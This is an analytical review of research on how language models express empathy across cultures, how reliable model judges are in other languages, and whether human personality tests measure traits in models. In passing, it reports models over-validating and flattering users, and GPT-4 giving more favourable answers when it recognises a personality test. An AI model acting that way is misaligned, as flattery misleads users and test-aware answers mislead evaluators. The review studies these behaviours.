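When the researchers asked why models' replies sound awkward, the Korean speakers complained of overreaction and said the replies felt burdensome. They put more weight on *nunchi*, the skill of sensing what others feel and where one stands with them. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) note in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* that people often judge models' replies more empathic than human ones when they don't know who wrote them. The two findings are compatible because people don't always want the more empathic reply from someone they barely know.

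Still, the experiment does not prove an excess of empathy. Option d was the longest reply, the only one written by a model and always the last of the ready-made options, so a preference for length, for machine-written prose or for that position would produce the same result. Much of d in the language-school example is also advice, which adds nothing to the score under a scheme like EPITOME. "Too talkative" might be a fairer description than "too empathetic". The models were also playing a son or a friend, and Koreans may want something different from an assistant.

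The researchers conclude that neither a larger model nor extra training on Korean reliably helped. These are the correlations with the Korean speakers' choices:

| Model | Original version | Version with extra Korean training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.05 | −0.06 |

The result for extra training is plausible. The researchers did not identify its cause, but one of the Korean versions seems, from its name, to have been trained to answer questions about Wikipedia articles. That would improve its Korean without teaching it to be brief with a close friend.

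I would not rely on the result for model size, because the researchers' list of models swaps the download addresses of the 3B and 70B models. If their scores are swapped too, the original Llama models improve with size, from 0.09 to 0.19 to 0.29.

*Culturally-Aware Conversations* (Havaldar, Rai and colleagues, 2025) compared eight countries, using only English. Its 48 conversations involve situations such as giving criticism, accepting food and talking about one's achievements, so they test conversational style more than empathy. Each has five possible replies that say much the same thing in different styles, ranging for instance from proud to humble. Five models had to choose the reply that best suited a given country. On average, they were right most often for the United States and the Netherlands (both 64%) and least often for India (49%).

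This looks like a Western bias, but the scoring makes it uncertain. Only three people per country rated the replies, and the more they disagreed, the more answers counted as correct. Random guessing would succeed 60% of the time if the three raters each chose a different reply, but only 20% of the time if they all chose the same one. The models may therefore have scored better for Americans partly because the American raters disagreed more.

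### Writing the reply

Lee and colleagues also had their five models write replies to the Korean dialogues, and four native speakers in their twenties rated them from 1 to 5. The table gives the averages for two of the five criteria:

| Model | Emotional reaction | Cultural appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.41 | 4.64 |
| EXAONE 3.0 | 3.34 | 3.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.80 | 2.94 |
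| Qwen2 7B | 2.25 | 2.14 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.33 | 2.04 |

EXAONE did much better than the three other small models and was ahead of them on all five criteria. Better Korean would explain this, since even the cultural criterion includes grammar. Lee and colleagues argue that the advantage must be cultural, because models of similar size should have similar language skills, but size is a poor guide to how well models write Korean when one has been trained on far more of it than the others. A later version, EXAONE 3.5, had a correlation of only 0.04 with Korean speakers in the discourse completion task, so writing acceptable replies and choosing the fitting one may be quite different skills.

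*I Understand How You Feel* (Pang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies emotional validation in English and Japanese. Validating a feeling means telling someone that it is understandable, as in "It makes sense that you feel frustrated". Therapists value validation, but it soon sounds hollow if every reply contains it, so a model has to decide when to validate as well as what to say.

To test the timing of validation, Pang and colleagues used conversations in which a classifier had marked most of the validating replies. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, read a few examples and then decided whether the next reply should validate. In Japanese, it chose to validate in 99.94% of the cases where the original speaker had, but only 39% of its validations matched the original speaker's. If it had validated every time, about 37% would have matched. In English, it chose to validate in 68% of the cases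 where the original speaker had, and 43% of its validations matched.

This suggests that the model overdoes validation in Japanese in particular, but the original replies are a weak standard. They record what one person happened to say, and validating at another moment need not be a mistake. Pang and colleagues therefore also asked three native speakers per language about 100 messages. From the precision and recall they report, we can calculate how often people and the model thought a validating reply should follow:

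| | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 63% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano, no examples | 45% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano, three examples | 81% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano, told to think step by step | 90% | 91% |

With three examples in the prompt, the model validated more often than native speakers did, by 18 points in English and 17 in Japanese. Without examples, it validated less often than people did. Whether this model validates too often therefore depends more on the prompt than on the language.

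The Japanese speakers also wanted validation slightly more often than the English speakers, which you would not expect from research on Asian Americans' preference for unspoken support. But the sample is small, and GPT-4.1 mini translated part of the Japanese material from English, so some of the Japanese messages describe Americans' problems.

Another model scored the wording of the replies. Pang and colleagues report that English replies were better at acknowledging feelings, and suggest that the causes include English-heavy training data and Japanese habits such as indirectness and *aizuchi*, the short sounds a listener makes to show attention. With three examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.05 for acknowledging feelings in English and 4.37 in Japanese, while GPT-4.1 Nano scored 5.68 and 5.61. If the scoring clashed with Japanese manners, both models should have scored clearly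 lower in Japanese, so the more likely cause of Llama's gap is its ability in Japanese.

### Is the same empathy in every language the right target?

The "translate then evaluate" method of Gupta and colleagues also compares replies across languages, as does *SPLIT* (2026) for English and Ukrainian. We can write the empathy profile *e* of a reply as three digits, with a 1 or a 0 each for emotional reaction, interpretation and exploration. The consistency of a language is then

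*C* = (1/*n*) × Σ [*e*(English reply) = *e*(translated reply)]

where *n* is the number of prompts and the square brackets equal 1 if the two profiles are identical and 0 otherwise.

Of the two invented replies to the grieving man, the English one contains all three signals, so its profile is (1, 1, 1). The Polish one contains only condolences, so its profile is (1, 0, 0). The profiles differ in two digits, so the pair scores 0. If 82 of 100 pairs have identical profiles, the consistency is 0.82.

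The pair would also score 0 if only one digit differed, or if the Polish reply were the warmer one, so we can't tell from a low figure which language gets more empathy. Nor can we conclude from a high figure that the replies suit anybody, because two equally overbearing replies match perfectly. If Polish readers did prefer condolences and advice, a model that learned this would score lower. Gupta and colleagues defend consistency because it makes treatment predictable and equal, which is a reasonable aim but different from cultural fit.

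Consistency in empathy also does not simply follow language skill. Aya Expanse 8B, a small model from Cohere built for many languages, scored 0.65 for consistency in empathy and 0.42 for giving the same facts as in English. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.60 and 0.64, so it conveyed the facts much more consistently but varied its empathy slightly more. This variation might be adaptation, or just the randomness of its replies. To find out, we would need to know how often two English replies to the same message have the same profile.

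### Telling the model who the user is

A model may also change its tone when it knows something about the user. Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, described the user to the model instead of asking the model to play somebody. They combined eight cultural regions, four genders and six age groups, with the option of leaving each one out, for a total of 315 personas. Four models read 300 personal accounts of emotional experiences, named the emotion and wrote a reply. (Malik and colleagues call the first task affective empathy and the second cognitive empathy, although psychologists usually count understanding a feeling as cognitive.)

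A classifier scored the replies on the three EPITOME signals, each from 0 to 2. The table shows how much the scores of Llama 3 70B moved when the description included an attribute, compared with when it did not:

| Attribute | On its own | Combined with others |
|---|---|---|
| Culture | −0.066 to 0.073 | 0.005 to 0.108 |
| Age | −0.206 to 0.176 | −0.062 to 0.160 |
| Gender | −0.613 to 0.133 | −0.512 to 0.181 |

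Culture had the smallest effect. Every culture raised the score slightly when combined with other attributes, by at most the equivalent of about one reply in nine moving up one level. Combining attributes could almost cancel a large effect. For example, giving the user's age as 55 or over lowered the explorations score by 0.667 when age was the only attribute, but by only 0.003 when there were others.

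Malik and colleagues stress that the models read weaker emotions into the accounts of users from Confucian cultures, and showed these users less empathy than they showed any other group. It is unclear how much weaker the models judged these emotions to be. They report in the text that emotional intensity was around 0.40 lower on a scale from 0 to 1, which would be a dramatic difference. But their summary for Llama lists effects on anger of −0.035 with culture alone and −0.041 in combination, which would be negligible. The smaller figures fit better with the other effects on recognised emotion in the same summary.

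Even a real reduction might not be a fault, because Malik and colleagues compared the models with data on how strongly people in different regions feel emotions, not with the replies those people would like to receive. Korean speakers did prefer short replies to their friends. The content of the models' replies is a more obvious problem. "Filial" and "piety" were among the words that most distinguished Llama's replies to Confucian users, which suggests that it changed what it talked about to fit a stereotype more than it adjusted its warmth.

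### Poor language skills or different norms?

When a model does worse in Korean than in English, it may have misunderstood the Korean, or it may have understood and applied American expectations. The remedies differ, since more Korean text might cure the first problem but not necessarily the second. To separate them, researchers can keep one country's answers as the standard and change only the language of the question. CULEMO allows this comparison. The table shows accuracy when the prompt named the country:

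| Country and language | GPT-4, English | GPT-4, local language | Gemini 1.5 Flash, English | Gemini 1.5 Flash, local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, Arabic | 55% | 48% | 56% | 56% |
| Germany, German | 51% | 50% | 46% | 48% |
| Ethiopia, Amharic | 54% | 29% | 51% | 51% |
| India, Hindi | 40% | 40% | 41% | 41% |
| Mexico, Spanish | 64% | 65% | 62% | 64% |

GPT-4 scored 25 points lower when the questions about Ethiopia were in Amharic. The correct answers were the same, so the drop is almost certainly due to weak Amharic. Gemini's score did not drop, but its answers still differed from Ethiopians' about half the time. For India, both models were wrong on about 60% of the questions in either language, so poor Hindi is not the main cause. The models may lack information about Indian norms, or the answer key may misrepresent Indians, as the German key seems to misrepresent Germans.

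Naming the country had less effect than Belay and colleagues suggest. Their tables show that GPT-4's accuracy in Hindi was 40% with the country named and 41% without it, although they write that naming it raised accuracy by 21 points.

Dai and colleagues made a similar comparison with Gemma 3 27B. On Japanese questions with pictures, the model was right 30% of the time with instructions in Japanese, 44% with instructions in English and 39% with instructions in Arabic. The researchers suspect that a Japanese prompt brings out stereotypes about Japan, but they did not test this. Poor language skills alone don't explain the results well, unless Gemma follows instructions better in Arabic than in Japanese.

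Researchers can also change the culture while keeping the language the same, as Havaldar and colleagues did. If a test is entirely in English, a model's poor Hindi can't explain a low score for India, although the scoring rule might. Malik and colleagues also used only English, but they had no local standard for a good reply. Their results therefore show that models treat users differently, but not which users they treat worse.

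The Korean discourse completion task suggests a difference in norms, because the speakers found models' replies fluent but overdone. This evidence would be stronger if the long reply had not also been the machine-written one. Korean Empathetic Dialogues changes language and culture together, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot fully separate their effects. They could separate them much better by translating their rewritten dialogues into English while keeping the Korean answers and cultural details such as seaweed soup.

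## Who can judge whether a reply is empathetic in another culture?

Native speakers are the obvious people to judge replies in their own language, but hiring them is slow and expensive. Researchers therefore often use other language models to score the replies, which works only if the models' scores resemble people's. When a Ukrainian speaker and three model judges scored replies in English and Ukrainian, they disagreed about whether the English or the Ukrainian replies were better adapted to the user.

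### Replies to Ukrainians in crisis

*SPLIT* contains 500 messages of the kind that Ukrainians affected by the war might send, 100 each about stress, panic, loneliness, tension and displacement within the country. Its author, Anna Chorna, had worked on a Telegram support chatbot and noticed that the chatbot's English and Ukrainian replies differed in quality.

DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answered each message in both languages, for a total of 3,000 replies. GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the replies from 1 to 5 on three qualities, and Chorna averaged their scores. The qualities were empathetic accuracy (recognising what the user feels and responding without clichés), naturalness of the language, and cultural grounding (taking the user's language and background into account). One native Ukrainian speaker with excellent English scored 300 of the replies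 on the same scales.

| Quality | Model | Person, English | Person, Ukrainian | Model judges, English | Model judges, Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic accuracy | DeepSeek | 3.14 | 3.56 | 3.58 | 3.57 |
| | Gemini | 3.44 | 2.72 | 3.49 | 3.39 |
| | Llama | 3.70 | 2.58 | 3.62 | 3.38 |
| Naturalness | DeepSeek | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.79 | 4.05 |
| | Gemini | 3.56 | 2.70 | 3.56 | 3.84 |
| | Llama | 3.92 | 2.16 | 3.73 | 3.58 |
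| Cultural grounding | DeepSeek | 3.54 | 3.74 | 2.77 | 3.63 |
| | Gemini | 3.70 | 2.50 | 2.60 | 3.32 |
| | Llama | 3.26 | 2.16 | 2.74 | 3.31 |

The human judge's cultural grounding score for Gemini fell from 3.70 in English to 2.50 in Ukrainian, while the model judges' score rose from 2.60 to 3.32. Llama's scores moved in the same directions. A developer who relied on the model judges would conclude that both systems adapt to Ukrainians better in Ukrainian than in English, and would see no reason to fix either one.

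The model judges did better at comparing systems within Ukrainian. Like the human judge, they ranked DeepSeek first, Gemini second and Llama third on all three qualities, although they scored Gemini and Llama almost equally on two of them.

Chorna suspects that the model judges reward politeness, coherence and correct grammar, while the person noticed stiff or translated phrases. This would explain why the judges were lenient about naturalness, but not why they scored the Ukrainian replies higher than the English ones on cultural grounding. They may have counted the use of Ukrainian itself as cultural adaptation, but the study did not test this.

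### What the correlations mean

The person and the model judges scored the same 300 replies, and their scores correlated at 0.198 for empathetic accuracy, 0.149 for naturalness and −0.095 for cultural grounding. Squaring these correlations shows that one set of scores predicts about 4%, 2% and 1% of the variation in the other. The first two correlations are statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce them, but they are weak. The third is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

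The negative sign may therefore come from combining the two languages, so it does not show that the model judges dislike what Ukrainians like. Suppose a person scores two English replies 4 and 5 and two Ukrainian replies 1 and 2, while the model judges score the English replies 2 and 3 and the Ukrainian replies 4 and 5. They agree about which reply is better in each language, but the correlation across all four is −0.71. Something similar may have happened here, since the six pairs of averages for cultural grounding in the table correlate at −0.35. Separate correlations for English and Ukrainian would show whether the judges can at least tell better Ukrainian replies from worse ones.

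Combining the languages also hides the size of the judges' errors. If we take the person's scores as correct, the table implies that the judges' scores for cultural grounding were about 0.8 points too low in English and 0.6 too high in Ukrainian. These errors mostly cancel when the languages are combined, so the judges' average was only 0.11 points below the person's.

Weak agreement on single replies is fairly common. When Contreras compared human and model judges' scores reply by reply, the correlations ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. The two agreed much more closely on each tested model's average score, because random errors cancel out over many replies. But averaging does not remove an error that raises the scores of all Ukrainian replies.

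### How far can we trust one rater?

Only one person scored the replies, so we do not know how far another Ukrainian would have agreed. In the closest comparison, by Pang and colleagues, native speakers of English and Japanese judged whether a message called for emotional validation. Their agreement was 0.45, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

If two Ukrainians' scores correlated at 0.45, a judge that perfectly captured their shared opinion would correlate with either of them at only √0.45, or 0.67. Dividing 0.198 by 0.67 gives 0.30, so an unreliable human rater might explain part of the weak agreement on empathy, but probably not most of it.

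The rater may also have been stricter in Ukrainian, since people notice awkward phrases more easily in their native language. But greater strictness should have lowered DeepSeek's Ukrainian scores too, and they stayed the same or rose. With several raters, researchers can correct for differences in strictness. Chance is also unlikely to explain the large drops. With about 50 replies per model and language, and individual scores that typically vary by a point, the margin of error for a difference between two averages is about 0.4 points. Gemini's and Llama's drops all exceed that, but DeepSeek's 0.20 rise in cultural grounding could be chance.

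The messages are another weakness. GPT-4o wrote them in English and Ukrainian, largely by machine translation, and a native speaker checked only 75 of the 500. Oddly worded messages may well lead to odd replies, so some of the drop in quality may come from the messages.

Chorna attributes DeepSeek's good results partly to its architecture. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its specialised parts for each piece of text, whereas Llama uses the whole network every time. This is conjecture, and her own results count against it, because Gemini's scores fell on all three qualities even though she describes it as a mixture-of-experts model too. The three models also differ in training data and much else, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of architecture.

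### Near-expert judgements in English

The case for model judges is much stronger in English. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025; since published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*) compared models with experts and with crowdworkers, people paid to do small online tasks. The study used 200 English conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to help. The conversations came from four collections, each with its own rating scheme, with 21 questions in total. The experts were three of the researchers, all specialists in communication, who rated the conversations independently.

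Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered the same questions. Their instructions explained what empathic communication is and included three examples with expert scores. The three models gave similar results, so the main analysis uses only Gemini.

Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The typical agreement between two experts was 0.58. Agreement with the experts' median rating was 0.60 for Gemini and 0.33 for the crowdworkers. (The article's discussion section gives 0.20 for the crowdworkers, but its table of results supports 0.33.) Agreement varied greatly between questions:

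| What the raters judged | Two experts | Gemini and experts | Crowdworkers and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the reply explore the person's feelings? | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Does it give practical advice? | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Would it make the person feel understood? | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Does it convey warmth or concern? | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Does it convey understanding? | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
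| Does it dismiss the person's emotions? | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Gemini's slight lead over the experts does not mean that it judges better than they do, because the median of three ratings is less erratic than a single expert's rating and therefore easier to agree with. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) warns of the same effect in its own comparison, where two model judges agreed with the average of two experts at 0.63 to 0.72.

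The last row of the table shows that Gemini was poor at recognising when a reply dismissed someone's feelings. This is the most worrying result for anyone who wants to use a model to check emotional support, because dismissing someone's feelings is among the worst mistakes in such a reply.

### Why both results can be right

The Northwestern raters mostly judged what is visible in the text, such as whether a reply contains a question about feelings. Cultural grounding is harder to judge because it requires knowing what a Ukrainian would normally say and want to hear. Pang and colleagues found a similar difference among people, whose agreement was 0.75 on whether a reply validated someone's feelings but only 0.45 on whether validation was called for.

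The replies also differed between the studies. People wrote the replies in the Northwestern study, and the samples from three of its four collections deliberately included replies that crowdworkers had rated very high or very low. The Ukrainian study used replies from three fluent models to similar messages. When replies are much alike, small differences of opinion affect the correlation more. The choice of statistic does not explain the gap, because weighted kappa also penalises a judge for being too generous or too strict, and correlation does not.

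A third difference is that Gemini had examples scored by the experts whose judgements it was supposed to match. Its results show that a model can learn to apply American communication scholars' scheme to English conversations. They don't show that the scheme suits Ukrainians, or that the model would apply it equally well in Ukrainian.

### Model judges in other languages

Researchers often assume that a model judge that works in English also works in other languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings...* (2026) reviewed 33 studies that used model judges in several languages or in languages with little digital text. Of these, 23 compared the judge with people or known answers in at least one language, but some did not do so in the languages that mattered. In one study, researchers built a judge of dialogue coherence for five languages but compared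 it with human ratings only in English.

The review also cites two studies of models as judges. Hada and colleagues tested GPT-4 in nine languages and found that when people disagreed about a text, GPT-4 tended to give it a high score, especially in languages with little digital text or a non-Latin script. The leniency about Ukrainian, which uses the Cyrillic alphabet, fits this pattern. Watts and colleagues found that model judges agreed less with people when replies involved cultural nuances.

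Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested consistency by giving judges the same material in 25 languages and treating each language as a separate rater. Average agreement between the languages was about 0.3, on a scale where 0 is chance, and neither larger models nor multilingual training clearly improved it. This score may overstate how inconsistent the judges were. The answers were all correct, and a judge that approved 95% of them in each language and made its mistakes at random would score about 0, because chance alone would produce nearly the same agreement.

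A judge can be consistent across languages and still be inaccurate. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), one judge was most consistent on a set of exam questions (0.55), but only 56% of its verdicts were right. On a test about how stories end, 74% of its verdicts were right, with a consistency of only 0.24. Neither test involves empathy, but the results show that a judge could give a reply the same score in English and Ukrainian because it made the same mistake in both languages.

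### The people being supported

So far, all the judges have been outsiders reading replies to someone else. Suh and colleagues asked the users themselves. They had 109 employees of a large technology company hold 695 conversations in English, each with one of four chatbots, about work, personal problems or practical tasks. After each conversation, the employees rated every reply on overall empathy and seven aspects of it, including whether the chatbot had understood their feelings and their point of view.

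GPT-4o then read 672 of the conversations and predicted the users' average ratings. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the actual ratings. On a five-level scale, it chose the right level 49% of the time, compared with 47% for always guessing "very good". It came within one level 96% of the time, compared with 97% for always guessing "good". GPT-4o could therefore tell better conversations from worse ones to some extent, but it was little use for predicting an individual user's rating.

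Empathy is hard to judge partly because the transcript does not show everything a user wants. One participant typed "simple steps to adopt", meaning leadership skills, and got an answer about adopting a child. An outsider might have found that answer kind and helpful. The same participant marked the chatbot down for not offering videos, but had never asked for any. All the conversations were in English, and most of the participants were native speakers, so a judge from another culture would probably miss even more.

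*MATE* (Hong, Choi and colleagues, 2025) examines how users' impressions change during a conversation. In two experiments with 29 and 53 young Koreans, each participant and GPT-4o took turns answering 33 increasingly personal questions. Participants rated how close they felt to the chatbot after each third of the conversation and gave interviews at the end.

In the first experiment, several participants found the chatbot's empathy hollow. One said it picked out keywords and returned generic sympathy. Yet their ratings of closeness kept rising, so a researcher who looked only at the ratings would have seen no problem.

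In the second experiment, GPT-4o revised each reply before sending it, to sound more natural and avoid automatic agreement. Participants felt closer to the chatbot at first than those in the first experiment had (2.87 versus 2.26 on a seven-point scale), but by the end the difference was no longer statistically significant. Among participants whose chatbot had a personality designed to match their own, 10 of 16 found it too positive or agreeable, compared with 1 of 13 in the first experiment. One called it "almost too inhumanly positive".

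Hong and colleagues then applied the EPITOME classifiers to English translations of the replies. The scores did not differ significantly between 20 participants who had found the empathy hollow or excessive and 9 who had found it fitting. Twenty-nine people are too few to rule out a moderate difference, and translation may have removed some of the tone. Still, the result makes sense, because EPITOME cannot mark warmth as excessive. Koreans in the discourse completion task had also complained of overreaction, but neither study included people from another country, so we cannot tell how much of the complaint is specifically Korean.

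Users and experts can disagree too. For six questions in the Northwestern study, Kumar and colleagues also had ratings from the people who had received the support. Crowdworkers agreed with these recipients more (weighted kappa of 0.33) than experts did (0.11). Ordinary readers may have a better sense of what comforts people. But Kumar and colleagues suggest that recipients and crowdworkers may both simply give generous ratings, since weighted kappa is higher when two raters are equally generous.

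There are good reasons not to leave the judgement entirely to the recipient. In Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy*, the researcher Matthew Groh warns of over-validation, such as assuring someone that they did everything right to avoid a hard truth. *EmplifAI* (She, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) gives a blunter example from its collection of Japanese medical dialogues. A patient says angrily that the doctor does not care about his suffering. The supporter replies that he totally understands and tells the patient to punch the doctor. The patient might well feel understood, but the researchers treat such replies as harmful and had reviewers change or remove them.

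## Do personality tests written for people measure a trait in a model?

A questionnaire needs no judge, because the model returns numbers and the researcher averages them. But the average describes a personality only if the numbers depend on the content of the statements. A model might instead tend to give high or low numbers whatever it is rating.

### How reverse-keyed items expose response bias

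A model that answers 4 to "Start conversations" may be describing itself as outgoing, or it may just favour 4s. A model that consistently describes itself as outgoing will answer 2 to the reverse-keyed statement "Don't talk a lot", while one that favours 4s will answer 4 again.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, turn this into two equations. On a scale from 1 to 5:

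- average answer to ordinary statements = trait + bias
- average answer to reverse-keyed statements, before reversal = 6 − trait + bias

If the two averages are 4.0 and 3.0, the trait is 3.5 and the bias is 0.5. With only ordinary statements, we would have only the first average, and 4.0 could equally mean a trait of 4.0 with no bias or a trait of 3.0 with a bias of 1.

The equations also imply that if many respondents differ mainly in the trait, those who give high answers to the ordinary statements will give low answers to the reverse-keyed ones, so the two averages will correlate negatively. If the respondents differ mainly in bias, the averages will correlate positively.

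### Response bias in 56 models

Meyer and colleagues gave the 300-statement IPIP-NEO to 46 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and ten proprietary ones, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4. Each statement came in a fresh conversation, with randomness turned off. The human answers came from 20,993 people in John Johnson's data. These are the correlations between the ordinary and the reverse-keyed averages:

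| Trait | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 |

Under the two equations, the share of variation that comes from bias is (1 + correlation) ÷ 2. This gives 81–90% for the models and 9–16% for people.

Five of the models gave the same number to every statement. Without them, the correlations for models fall to between 0.55 and 0.74, and the share of bias is still 78–87%.

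Another possible explanation is that language models often misread negated sentences. Many reverse-keyed statements contain a "not", so a model might answer "Don't talk a lot" as if it were "Talk a lot". Meyer and colleagues repeated the calculation using only reverse-keyed statements without a negation, such as "I keep my cool" for neuroticism. The correlations changed by between −0.03 and +0.08, so misread negations explain very little.

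The 81–90% is a share of the differences between models, not of any one model's score. If developers had all trained much the same personality into their assistants, even a small bias would account for most of the differences. The models' estimated traits do lie close together, near the middle of the scale.

The result also applies less strongly to the best-known assistants. The proprietary models' typical bias matched a typical person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Size made little difference among the open models. Some models lean towards high numbers and others towards low ones, so a general tendency to agree would not explain the bias.

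Response bias also undermines a common argument for trusting these tests, that a model's answers are consistent. Meyer and colleagues added 24 tests of attitudes to risk and compared how well the statements in each test correlated with one another. In the models, this consistency depended almost entirely on how many statements were reverse-keyed (a correlation of −0.95, against −0.41 in people). Tests with few or no reverse-keyed statements had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists would normally call good to excellent, but the consistency disappeared on balanced tests.

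### How bias can look like a cultural difference

Most of the cross-cultural experiments compare one model's responses in two languages. This comparison cancels out a bias that is equally strong in both languages, but not one that changes with the language.

Its effect depends on the share *p* of reverse-keyed statements:

score = trait + (1 − 2*p*) × bias

When a quarter of the statements are reverse-keyed, the score is the trait plus half the bias. Suppose a model's agreeableness is 3.6 in both English and Polish, but its bias is 0.2 in English and 0.8 in Polish:

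| | English | Polish |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer, ordinary statements | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Average answer, reverse-keyed statements | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Reverse-keyed average after reversal | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| **Score with a quarter reverse-keyed** | **3.7** | **4.0** |
| **Score with half reverse-keyed** | **3.6** | **3.6** |

A researcher using the first questionnaire would report that the model is 0.3 points more agreeable in Polish, even though the trait has not changed. The error cancels out on the balanced questionnaire. The US–Korea experiment with GPT-4 avoids this error because the Ten-Item Personality Inventory pairs one ordinary statement with one reverse-keyed statement for each trait. AIPsychoBench is a varied collection, so the risk differs between its subscales.

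Balancing works less well near the ends of the scale. If the trait is 4.5 and the bias 0.8, the ordinary answers would average 5.3, but the scale stops at 5. The balanced score is then 4.35 instead of 4.5.

Some evidence suggests that bias changes with language. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish, wording each question several ways, such as "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?". He concludes that the models lean towards "no" in English, whether that answer signals agreement or disagreement, and that German and Polish show no clear pattern.

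His own counts point to something else. Braun compares the number of times a model answered "no" to the "disagree" question with the number of times it chose "void" when offered "valid" or "void". But a "no" to that question means that the clause *is* valid, so the comparison should be with "valid". A simpler check is to put the two questions together, as with ordinary and reverse-keyed statements. A consistent respondent says yes to exactly one of them, so half of all the answers should be yes. The table shows the actual share, calculated from Braun's counts:

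| Model | English | German | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 48% | 64% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 60% | 43% | 58% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 64% | 58% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 67% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 50% | 66% |

Four of the five models are biased towards answering yes in English, as people are. GPT-4o shows almost no bias in English or German but a clear bias towards yes in Polish, as in the invented example. However, the English questions come from seven datasets and the German and Polish ones from a single dataset each, so the choice of datasets could explain some of the difference between languages.

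These models date from 2024 and early 2025. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that newer models, including ones trained to reason step by step, still have an extreme preference for answering yes or for answering no, depending on the model. It also cites earlier work suggesting that researchers can often remove such a preference by measuring it separately and correcting for it.

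### Flattering answers

Balanced scales do not protect against social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. A respondent who wants to seem kind ticks 5 for "Sympathize with others' feelings" and 1 for "Insult people", just as a kind respondent would, so the equations above include this bias in the trait. Even the 10–19% of the variation that Meyer and colleagues do not attribute to response bias may therefore include some social desirability bias.

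In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a 100-statement Big Five questionnaire, either one statement at a time or in batches. With 20 statements per prompt instead of one, its conscientiousness score rose from 3.25 to 4.20 and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The average shift over the five traits was 0.82 points, or 1.20 standard deviations of human scores.

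GPT-4 seems to have recognised the test, since it identified the statements as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time when shown just five of them. Telling it that it was taking a Big Five test shifted its answers about as much as asking five questions at once. When Salecha and colleagues reverse-keyed all the statements, the shift fell by about half, so a tendency to agree with any statement may have caused some of the shift, but not all of it.

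An effect this large matters for comparisons between languages. The Big Five appears far more often in English text than in, say, Amharic, so a model might recognise the test more readily and describe itself more favourably in English. Nobody seems to have tested this. Presenting statements one at a time, as Serapio-García and colleagues did, at least gives the model fewer clues that it is taking a personality test.

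### Self-report and behaviour

Even a questionnaire free of both biases would have to predict what the model does. Contreras wrote items about the behaviour of language models and reverse-keyed about half of them. In the finished questionnaire, the ordinary and reverse-keyed items differed by at most 0.22 points within a scale. But the models' self-ratings hardly agreed with people's ratings of their replies, so response bias is not the only problem.

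Self-ratings failed most clearly on guardedness, the tendency to refuse or hedge. People rated this quality more reliably than any other, but their ratings correlated at −0.14 with the models' self-ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40. This is fairly close to the highest correlation that the unreliable human ratings would allow, but with 25 models the margin of error includes zero. Models that called themselves verbose also did not write noticeably longer replies (the correlation with word count was 0.12).

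Model judges may make self-reports look more accurate than they are. For responsiveness, roughly how well a model adapts to the user, models' self-ratings correlated at 0.53 with model judges' scores but only 0.18 with the scores of people reading the same replies. A researcher who checked a Polish questionnaire against a model judge alone might wrongly conclude that it works.

### Measurement invariance between models and people

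Comparing a model's score with a national average requires measurement invariance between models and people, as well as between countries. In *Position* (2025), Sühr, Dorner and colleagues call for tests designed specifically for AI. They argue that if invariance fails, either the test is flawed or personality works differently in models, if models have a personality at all.

Personality tests written for people have repeatedly failed to measure a trait in models. Contreras reports that Dorner and colleagues gave three models a 60-statement version of the Big Five Inventory in 2023. The models often agreed with both a statement and its opposite, by up to 1.5 scale points, and their answers did not group into the five traits. Cronbach's alpha still looked good on some scales.

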